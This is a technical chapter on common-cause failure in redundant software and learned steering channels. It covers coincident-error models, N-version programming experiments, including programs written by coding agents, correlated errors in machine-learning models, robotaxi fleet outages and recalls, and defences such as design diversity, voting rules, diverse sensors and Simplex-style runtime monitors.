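Suppose many teams each write a lane-keeping program by hand from the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors, and we can read θ(x) as the difficulty of x.

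A project now picks two programs at random, independently of each other. On input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the mean failure probability and Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² is the variance of difficulty. If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be (E[θ])². A variance is never negative, so the true probability is never lower than this. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two are equal only if every input that has a chance of occurring is equally difficult.

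If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. This happens even though the teams never communicated and the project chose the programs independently.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, for example because the sun is low. Each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the others. The mean failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. The actual probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. The table shows how the result changes if the mean stays at 0.001 but the difficulty is spread differently across inputs.

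| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Chance that both versions fail | Ratio to independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

An engineer who tests each version alone measures a failure rate of 0.001 in every row, and so can't tell from the individual rates which row applies.

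The model also covers N-version programming, in which several separately written versions run in parallel and the majority decides the output. With three versions, at least two fail on a hard input with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Since 1% of inputs are hard, the system fails on 0.028% of all inputs, compared with 0.1% for a single version. This failure rate is 3.6 times lower, but it would be more than 300 times lower if the versions failed independently.

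Voting can even do harm. If each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong with probability 0.648.

These results are averages over all the versions a project might have obtained. A particular pair of versions may share none of their failures or nearly all of them.

### Different methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both versions come from the same population of programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. If a(x) and b(x) are the failure probabilities of the two methods on input x, then

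P(both fail) = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose half of all driving is at night. Programs built by the first method fail with probability 0.0002 by day and 0.0018 at night, and the figures are reversed for the second method. Programs built by either method therefore fail with probability 0.001 on average. The probability that a program from the first method and one from the second both fail is 0.0002 × 0.0018 = 0.00000036, both by day and at night. That is about a third of the estimate that assumes independent failures, which is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

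Using different methods does not guarantee this benefit. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses an equation of the same form for flaws that both the builder and the tester of a program miss. He notes that if one underlying difficulty makes inputs harder for both, the covariance cannot be negative. For instance, heavy rain might hamper every method that relies on a camera.

Negative covariance can also lower the joint failure rate by much less than positive covariance can raise it. When each version fails once in 1,000 demands, negative covariance can prevent at most one joint failure per million demands, while positive covariance can add almost 1,000.

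### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. They all used the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Many of the 15 conditions the system checks involve geometry, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle.

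Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers gave every program a different set, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 true-or-false results for an input differed from those of a reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

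The overlap varied too much between pairs for a single β to fit them all. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs, but no Virginia program failed on any of those.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. In one case, two programs tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but did not check for 180 degrees, which also means a straight line. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and the first program failed on the same inputs in all 37 cases.

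Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same input. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

The published counts imply that voting still helped, since a three-version system would have failed on about 37 of the million inputs on average, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the three-version system would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this problem and that reliability estimates that assume independence could be too optimistic, but they did not claim that N-version programming never works.

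### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped introduce N-version programming, rejected the experiment as a test of the method. He and three former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that the problem was small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

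They point out that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They concede, however, that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests.

The critics cited a later UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Their own experiment supports this, and the four programs that compared cosines show that the reverse is also true. The UCLA study reported no failure rates, so it could not show whether the programs failed independently.

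Further tests of the six UCLA programs after acceptance found five faults, and two of these were identical. The numbers are small, but they fit a suggestion in the 1986 paper that ordinary testing removes one-off faults more easily than shared ones.

The NASA-led study is the strongest answer to the critics. Its teams at four universities wrote 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. The researchers ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and again rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Critics can still object that students wrote the programs, but that objection also applies to the UCLA experiments. Professional programmers might make fewer mistakes, but nobody in the dispute had evidence that their mistakes would coincide less often.

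### Programs written by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The table compares the two experiments, with some figures calculated from the published counts.

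| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-version system | About 37 | 131 |

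The programs again did not fail independently. Comparing their excess of joint failures with the apparently larger excess in 1986 is misleading, because each input counts once, whether two programs fail on it or 18. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust).

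If θ is 18/48 on the 419 hard inputs and zero elsewhere, Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts about 133 failures for a three-version system, close to the measured average of 131.

Ron and colleagues present the fall from 387 failures to 131 as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. Much of this reduction came from outvoting the worst program. Without it, the other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, and the same pattern of shared failures implies that three-version systems drawn from them would average about 136. Voting protects well against one bad version but does little to correct a mistake that more than a third of the versions share.

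The experiment used one specification, and each combination produced only one program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

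All these experiments tested programs written from a specification, not learned controllers. The agents contain neural networks, but the code they wrote does not. The results show that developing programs separately does not ensure that they fail independently, but they do not give a value of β for channels A and B, whose behaviour comes from training data.

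## Why learned components fail together

Two teams that write control programs by hand usually share a specification. Two networks can share much more, including the recorded drives, the starting weights, the error that training minimises and the tools that turn the weights into a running program. Any of these can make channels A and B fail together.

### What channels A and B can share

The table shows how nine shared causes apply to the lane-keeping car. A pretrained base is a network already trained on a large general collection of images. Developers then adapt, or fine-tune, it to their own task.

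| Shared item | Example of a joint failure | Would a second network help? | Test that could reveal the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or labels | The recorded driver kept 20 cm left of centre | Yes, if its recordings lack the same habit | Measure both channels' offsets from a surveyed lane centre |
| Pretrained base | The base barely responds to yellow lines | Yes, if its own base responds to them | Compare joint failures of pairs with the same base and pairs with different bases |
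| Objective | Squared error favours steering between the branches of a fork | Not if it minimises the same error | Drive each channel through forks |
| Missing scenario | No recording shows a flooded road | Only if its own data include floods | Test conditions taken from accident reports, not from the training data |
| Sensor | Dirt covers the only camera | Not if it uses the same camera | Blur or shift the shared image and count joint failures |
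| Map | Roadworks moved the lane after the survey | Only if it can steer without the map | Move the lane in simulation but not on the map |
| Compiler | A fault changes an operation that both networks use | Perhaps, if it doesn't use that operation | Compare both compiled networks with a reference program |
| Processor | The chip overheats and slows down | Not on the same chip | Heat or overload the chip and count late commands |
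| Software update | An update sets the wrong camera height | Not if it receives the same update | Rerun stored drives with the update in one channel, then in both |

The last five causes could also disable two hand-written programs. The first four act through training, and better training doesn't necessarily remove them. Suppose that at a fork with a barrier in the middle, half the recorded drivers steer 6 degrees left and half steer 6 degrees right. If a network outputs angle u, its average squared error is ½(u − 6)² + ½(u + 6)² = u² + 36, which is smallest at u = 0. The better each channel minimises this error, the closer it comes to steering straight at the barrier, whatever its architecture.

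Datasets recorded separately can have the same gap. If two suppliers both record only in summer, neither dataset will show snow, even if the two share no images.

One way to check such a list is to count how many faults it would take to reach every channel. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) defines a similar count for groups of AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems, as the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough voters to decide the outcome. If A and B have separate cameras and only camera faults are considered, the count for the car is two. It falls to one if power faults are also considered and both cameras share a power supply.

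He and Yu prove that a group of any size can have a count of one, and that discovering another shared cause never raises the count. Three different models that read the same corrupted data stream have a count of one. Copies of a single model that read separate sources can have a count of two, but only if the analyst ignores faults in the model itself. The argument depends only on which faults reach which voters, so it also applies to steering networks. It doesn't give a probability, since a fault that reaches both channels may disable neither.

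### Measuring dependence

To measure dependence, engineers have to test both channels on the same cases, for example by driving the car through 10,000 bends with A steering and then through the same bends with B steering.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 9,840 | 60 | 9,900 |
| **A fails** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each channel succeeds on 99% of bends. They get the same verdict on 98.8% of bends, and independent channels with this accuracy would do so on 98.02%. The difference looks negligible because almost all the agreement comes from bends that both channels pass. Three other measures make the dependence visible:

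- The joint failure rate is 40 in 10,000, while independent channels would both fail on 1 in 10,000.
- The conditional failure probability, the chance that B fails on a bend where A has failed, is 40%. B's overall failure rate is 1%.
- Agreement beyond chance is (0.988 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or about 0.39. This measure, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the two channels always get the same verdict.

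In the beta-factor model, these counts correspond to a β of about 0.40.

When both channels have the same failure probability p, kappa equals the ordinary correlation ρ between their failures, and

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each channel fails with probability p = 0.001 and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.05, both channels fail together roughly 50 times as often as independent channels would, about the same as for a β of 5%. A statistician would normally call a correlation of 0.05 very weak, but a small correlation matters more when the channels are more reliable.

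Engineers need far fewer tests to show that two channels' failures are dependent than to measure how dependent they are. Suppose each channel fails on 5 of the 10,000 bends, and both fail on 2 of them. Independent channels would share 0.0025 failures on average, so 2 shared failures are strong evidence against independence. But the probability that one channel fails when the other does has a 95% interval of 12% to 77%.

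Splitting the results by condition can identify the cause of joint failures. Suppose the lens is dirty on 1% of bends, and each channel fails on half of those and on 1 in 1,000 of the others, independently within each condition. Over all bends, each channel fails on about 0.6% and both fail on 0.25%, roughly 70 times the rate for independent channels. In the same way, He and Yu separate dependence into a part that the shared cause explains and a part that remains once the state of that cause is known. The explained part works like the varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In this example, the state of the lens explains all of the dependence, but engineers can find that out only if they recorded it.

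Steering angles need more care than verdicts. If the channels' errors are c + a and c + b, where a and b are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the errors is

ρ = Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(a))

Suppose the steering error in each of two channels is the sum of a shared error, c, and a separate error, a, which is independent between channels and averages zero. If the standard deviation is 0.4 degrees for c and 0.2 for a, the correlation between the two channels' errors is 0.8. But if c is always 2 degrees, the correlation is zero because c doesn't vary, even though both channels steer 2 degrees wrong on average. Engineers should therefore report the average errors along with the correlation, and measure both against an independent reference.

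### Correlated errors in trained models

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin measured correlations between models' errors in three situations. They work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, and insurers can face many claims at once if customers' models fail together.

In the first situation, different kinds of model learned from the same data. The researchers trained six models to predict house prices in California, using data from 16,512 districts, and tested them on another 4,128. The errors of every pair were positively correlated. Three of the models, two of which combine many decision trees, had strongly correlated errors (a coefficient above 0.7, by the paper's convention). The errors of two small neural networks were also correlated with each other and with those of a simple linear formula.

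Some of this correlation would occur even between perfect models, because no model can predict the part of a house price that its inputs don't determine. That part enters every model's error, like c in the formula above, so high correlations on this task don't prove that the models learned the same mistakes.

The image experiment is closer to a car's perception task. The researchers trained classifiers on 2,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and aircraft, and tested them on 500. The errors of two convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other models. Two simpler neural networks also made closely correlated errors. This suggests that using a different architecture can reduce dependence even when the training data are the same. However, the other models included logistic regression and decision-tree methods,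 which few engineers would choose for steering a car from images. By the formula for P(both fail), even a weak correlation can also cause most of the joint failures of two reliable channels.

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models to classify financial news, the correlations were more widespread than among the image classifiers. They attribute this to the models' similar architecture. The models may also have learned from much of the same text before fine-tuning, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

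The second situation involves models with different inputs. The researchers trained eight house-price models by the same method and withheld a different one of the eight inputs from each. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated, and the correlations were strong among four models that kept the three most informative inputs (longitude, latitude and income). The lane-keeping car could have a similar problem if channel A used the camera and satellite positioning while channel B used the camera and wheel speeds. If the camera supplies nearly all the useful information, the extra sensors make the channels look more different than they are.

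In the third situation, the researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained image networks on each of four tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and classifying satellite images. They kept each pretrained network, or base, fixed and trained a small added layer of 64 neurons. Bases with higher average error rates on one task tended to have higher rates on the others. For example, two bases from the VGG family gave lower error rates on every task than two from the ResNet family.

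The result supports the claim that some bases are better than others for all four tasks. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that failures could spread from one base to many applications, which is a broader claim than the result supports. The tasks used different test images, so the experiment could not show whether two networks with the same base fail on the same image, which is what matters for channels A and B.

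The researchers used small samples and did not tune the models for accuracy, partly to get more varied errors. The rare errors of well-trained steering networks could be more or less correlated than these frequent ones. They also never trained one architecture on separately collected data for the same task, so the study gives no estimate of how much separate data would help.

An experiment could show whether shared data or shared architecture does more to make steering networks fail together. It would train pairs of networks in all four combinations of same or different data and same or different architecture, with several seeds for each, and test every network on the same bends. Suppose that when only the architecture differed, the second network failed on 40% of the bends where the first failed, and that when only the data differed, it failed on 10%. Engineers should then spend their money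 on a second set of recordings rather than a second architecture.

### Findings on language models

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 language models, or 703 pairs, on ten sets of test questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair, the researchers counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, and corrected the figure for chance.

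For example, if two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and at least one is wrong on 36%. Both are therefore wrong in 0.04/0.36, or 11%, of the cases where at least one is. If wrong answers to these questions match half the time among other models, the two models would share a wrong answer by chance in 5.6% of those cases. If they actually share one in 20% of those cases, the corrected score is (0.20 − 0.056)/(1 − 0.056), or about 0.15.

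To predict which pairs of models would share errors, Tieman and Markou collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better a compression program did on two models' texts together than separately, since texts with common patterns compress well together. After a correction for the mix of characters, the average score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar models to 0.086 among the most different. Similarity in meaning predicted shared errors poorly, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends of its range. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

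The correction for chance excludes some dependence that a safety engineer would want to count. If nearly every model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question, the baseline includes that agreement as expected. For a pair of redundant channels, such a question is a common cause of failure, so engineers should also report the uncorrected joint failure rate.

These numbers describe language models answering questions, so engineers can't use them as a β for steering networks. A steering network learns from images and outputs an angle, and feedback from the car may correct its error on the next image. Compressing text also has no obvious equivalent for steering angles. Still, the study gives engineers good reason to test two networks from different suppliers for shared failures before treating them as independent.

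### Adversarial inputs that fool both channels

Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial input made for one network may also mislead another, which researchers call transfer. A simplified calculation shows why transfer does not require the networks to be very similar.

For a small enough change to an image, a ReLU network's output changes in proportion to the change in each pixel. Suppose the image has 20,000 pixels, and raising any one of them by one brightness level moves network A's steering angle by 0.0005 degrees, to the left for some pixels and to the right for others. An attacker who changes every pixel by one level, choosing the direction that steers left, moves A's angle by 10 degrees. If each pixel moves network B's angle by the same amount as A's, and in the same direction for 60% of the pixels, the attack moves B's angle by (0.6 − 0.4) × 10 = 2 degrees. If the directions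 match only by chance, the effects nearly cancel, and B's angle typically moves by less than 0.1 degrees.

Testers can measure transfer as the share of inputs made to fool A that also fool B, but they need to compare it with the share for random changes of the same size. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks on A move B's angle by more than a degree in the same direction, but only five of 1,000 random changes do. The 30% transfer rate is then strong evidence that A and B share sensitivities, but it can't be used as β for ordinary driving because the attacker chose the inputs to defeat A.

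An attacker who has both networks can do better by searching for one change that moves both angles the same way. Unlike DeepXplore, which searches for disagreement, this attacker seeks the failures that comparing A with B would miss.

### One fault in every vehicle

The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so a software fault in one is present in all. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops in traffic once every 1,000 days on average. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each day. If they all come from one shared cause, all 1,000 cars stop on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The failure rate per car is the same in both cases, but only the simultaneous stops can block traffic across a city.

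On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

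Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble at first, but at about 5 p.m. their requests rose far above the usual number, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had ordinary causes such as congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders retrieved the other cars by hand.

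The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though that figure appears to be a count of stops rather than cars. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute and 30 requests arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 such workers in all. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

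Nobody has shown that a learned component was at fault. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A network's uncertainty about dark signals may have prompted some of the requests, but Waymo's account doesn't establish this. The cars shared a cautious rule and a limited supply of human help. Stopping to wait may be acceptable for one car, but hundreds of cars did it at once and obstructed the city.

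Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars need not request help at unlit traffic signals, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This removes one bottleneck, but the message is a shared input, and a wrong one could cause errors in every car that receives it.

More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan one evening in March 2026, some in fast-moving traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A message in one car mentioned a network issue, and a professor quoted in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* thought a communication breakdown was more likely. The Straits Times' *China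 resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July. The outage shows that many cars can fail together, but it is not evidence about learned software.

In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo changed the software, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The company suspended service in six cities in May (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026) and paused its San Francisco service in November when cars stalled in heavy rain.

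A shared fault can affect many cars at once, as when rain floods many streets on the same day, or one car at a time, as when a car meets a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they might pass a school bus with its red lights flashing. Most of the violations happened after the company had installed the remedy in every affected car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Regulators are investigating whether the remedy was adequate, while Waymo reports no citations since March 2026. If the remedy was inadequate, the update left the same weakness in every car that received it.

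In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other police hand signals. Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy when it announced the recalls, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

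Developers commonly use learned perception to recognise flooded roads, school buses and hand signals, so a learned component may well have contributed to these failures. But the news reports don't trace any of them to a particular network, and a hand-written rule about when to stop or drive on could have caused the same behaviour.

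## Defences against common-cause failure

A defence against common-cause failure works only if the cause doesn't reach two parts at once, or if it affects them differently. A second camera protects the lane-keeping car against a cracked lens, but not against fog. Engineers can therefore treat each defence as a claim that certain failures are independent, and test that claim.

### Making learned channels differ

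In N-version machine learning, several trained models do the same task and a rule combines their outputs, as in N-version programming. The Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba lists ways to make the versions differ, such as using different algorithms, program code, software libraries, training data, training procedures or parameters. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) combines a transformer, a type of network first developed for text, with models of other architectures.

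Training channels A and B on different recordings can prevent both from learning the same driver's habits. But Machida (2019) observes in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* that developers normally use all their data to train the best model they can. If they split 100,000 images evenly between two channels, each learns from only 50,000 and may fail more often. Channels with different architectures can both use all the data, but they inherit the same gaps in it.

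Buying the networks from two suppliers is weak evidence of independence. Ghanem makes this point about models that write code, whose suppliers train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test on the same collections. He recommends measuring the dependence between models again after every update.

Engineers can also vary the input. Two cameras at different angles produce different images of the same lane line, and a network that errs on one image may be right on the other. With a single camera, a program can shift or rotate copies of the image or add noise to them, but any dirt on the lens will still appear in every copy.

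### A model of overlapping errors

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, calculates how much two networks or two images can help. Suppose networks A and B each err on a fraction f of inputs. Let m be the share of A's errors that B also makes on the same image. Let v be the probability that A errs on a second image of the same scene when it has erred on the first. The table uses f = 0.2, m = 0.5 and v = 0.4, from Machida's numerical example.

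| Design | Probability that both outputs are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, one image | mf | 10% |
| One network, two images | vf | 8% |
| Two networks, two images | f × [m(v − f) + f(1 − v)] / (1 − f) | 5.5% |
| Independent errors | f² | 4% |

Using both kinds of diversity comes closest to independence in this example, but the ranking can change. If the two networks never erred on the same image, m would be zero, and two networks sharing one image would never both be wrong. Two networks with separate images would still both be wrong 3% of the time, because B could err on its image when A erred on the other.

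In the model, the system is correct whenever at least one output is correct. This holds only if something always selects the correct output. A disagreement between two steering networks doesn't show which one is wrong, so the car needs a third channel or a fallback.

Engineers also have to estimate m and v from tests. Machida later pointed out in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* that nobody can obtain either the full set of inputs on which a model errs or the distribution of inputs in real use.

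### What voting achieved

In the experiments on diversity, Machida trained several models to recognise handwritten digits and Belgian traffic signs. One group of three consisted of a convolutional network and two older machine-learning methods, a random forest and a support vector machine. Another consisted of three neural networks with different architectures. The models in each group learned from the same data.

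The table shows the number of wrong answers. A vote is wrong when at least two of the three versions are wrong. Most of the voting figures, and most of the predictions that assume independent failures, were calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Best single version | Majority of three | Predicted if independent | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, three algorithms | 109 | 193 | 15 | 66 |
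| 10,000 digits, three neural networks | 89 | 90 | 4 | 29 |
| 2,520 traffic signs, three algorithms | 130 | 230 | 73 | 86 |
| 2,520 traffic signs, three neural networks | 130 | 149 | 35 | 64 |

Majority voting never beat the best single version. When the three algorithms classified digits, the other two models outvoted the convolutional network on 20 images it had classified wrongly and 104 it had classified correctly. A majority vote improves on the best version only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which is difficult when the other versions are weaker and make the same mistakes.

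Developers don't always know in advance which version will be best, so it is also fair to compare voting with the average version. Nogueira and colleagues use "redundancy effectiveness" to mean the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the versions failed independently. It was between 18% and 24% in the four tests, compared with the 44% that they found for programs written by language models.

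These classifiers made errors far more often than a steering network should, and the three algorithms differed greatly in accuracy. The voting rule also counts a three-way disagreement as an error, whereas a car could treat it as a warning and switch to a fallback.

Altering the input helped on some images but not on others. Machida ran one convolutional network on each original image and on shifted, rotated and noisy copies. The network misread three of the 45 original stop signs, along with every altered copy of those three. It read the original and all three copies correctly for only 13 signs. A simpler network without convolution read all 45 correctly, although it made almost twice as many errors on traffic signs overall. Three errors are too few to base a choice of architecture on, but they show that average accuracy can't be used to tell which network will correctly read the images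 another misreads.

### The limits of any voting rule

A voting rule can only choose among the answers it receives. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) use this limit to bound the reliability that any rule can achieve. Suppose two detectors examine an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The upper bound is 2/3, because no rule can recover the dog. The lower bound is 1/3, because a rule should always keep the person. Averaging each bound over the images in a test set gives the bounds for the whole set.

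For the three algorithms on digits, the corresponding bounds are 95.6% and 99.3%, and the majority vote was right on 98.1%. Nagao and Machida consider a wide gap between the bounds desirable because it means the versions make different errors. But the gap is useful only if engineers have a rule for recognising when a minority of the versions is right.

The choice of rule also depends on which errors are dangerous. A car that accepts every object any detector reports misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for objects that aren't there. Requiring all detectors to agree has the opposite effect.

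Some proposals use voting protocols from distributed computing that tolerate units failing in arbitrary ways. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) suggests using 3f + 1 AI modules to tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules tolerate one. The protocol makes the working modules agree even if a faulty one sends different answers to different modules. It does not protect against a single cause that makes more than f modules wrong.

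In deVadoss and Artzt's driving example, four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. This is right if the object is a bag, but if it is a person, the four modules have outvoted the only correct one. They could all make this mistake if they learned from data with few people lying on the road. deVadoss and Artzt recommend diverse modules to avoid such shared errors, but they report no experiments that measure how many remain.

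### Different sensors and functions

Using sensors that work on different physical principles can prevent some common-cause failures that using different networks cannot. A camera needs light and contrast, whereas lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar measures it with radio waves. In the lane-keeping car, channel A could find the painted line with a camera while channel B measured the distance to the kerb with lidar. Dirt on the camera lens would then affect only channel A.

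*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes further ways to make driving systems differ. One network can compute steering directly from an image, while another system measures the lane and then plans a path by conventional methods. A car can also receive information from outside, such as a traffic light's state sent by radio, so that it need not rely on seeing the lamp. But if the lamp and the transmitter share a power supply, a power cut disables both.

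One argument for developing a camera system and a radar-lidar system separately is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose each system fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, engineers can support that claim with 30,000 failure-free hours for each system. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million failure-free hours.

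Multiplying two systems' failure rates can underestimate how often they fail together if the same conditions make both more likely to fail. Suppose each system fails in one of every 10,000 hours, it rains heavily in 1% of hours, and half of each system's failures occur in those hours. Each system then fails in one of every 200 rainy hours. Even if their failures are independent within rainy hours and within dry ones, they fail together about once in 4 million hours, or 25 times as often as the once in 100 million hours calculated by multiplying their overall rates. Testing each system separately could confirm its overall rate without revealing the higher rate of joint failure.

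Engineers can test the claim by recording both systems on the same drives and analysing each kind of weather separately. In the example, both fail in one of 40,000 rainy hours, so testing in heavy rain would reveal the problem about 100 times faster than testing in average weather. Engineers should also look for conditions that affect both sensors by different routes, such as snow, which can hide the painted line from the camera and bury the kerb that the lidar measures.

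Multiplying the systems' error rates also works for only one kind of error at a time. Suppose each system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and brakes for an obstacle that isn't there once in 100 hours. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, and their errors are independent, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes for nonexistent ones about twice in 100 hours.

### A simple fallback under a monitor

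The Simplex design relies on a fallback controller that is simpler than the learned one. The learned controller normally steers, while a runtime monitor checks whether the car is still in a state from which the fallback can recover. If the car has left those states or is about to, the monitor switches control to the fallback. Engineers can build the fallback from a short formula and prove its behaviour with methods that work on small systems, so they don't need to prove anything about the network.

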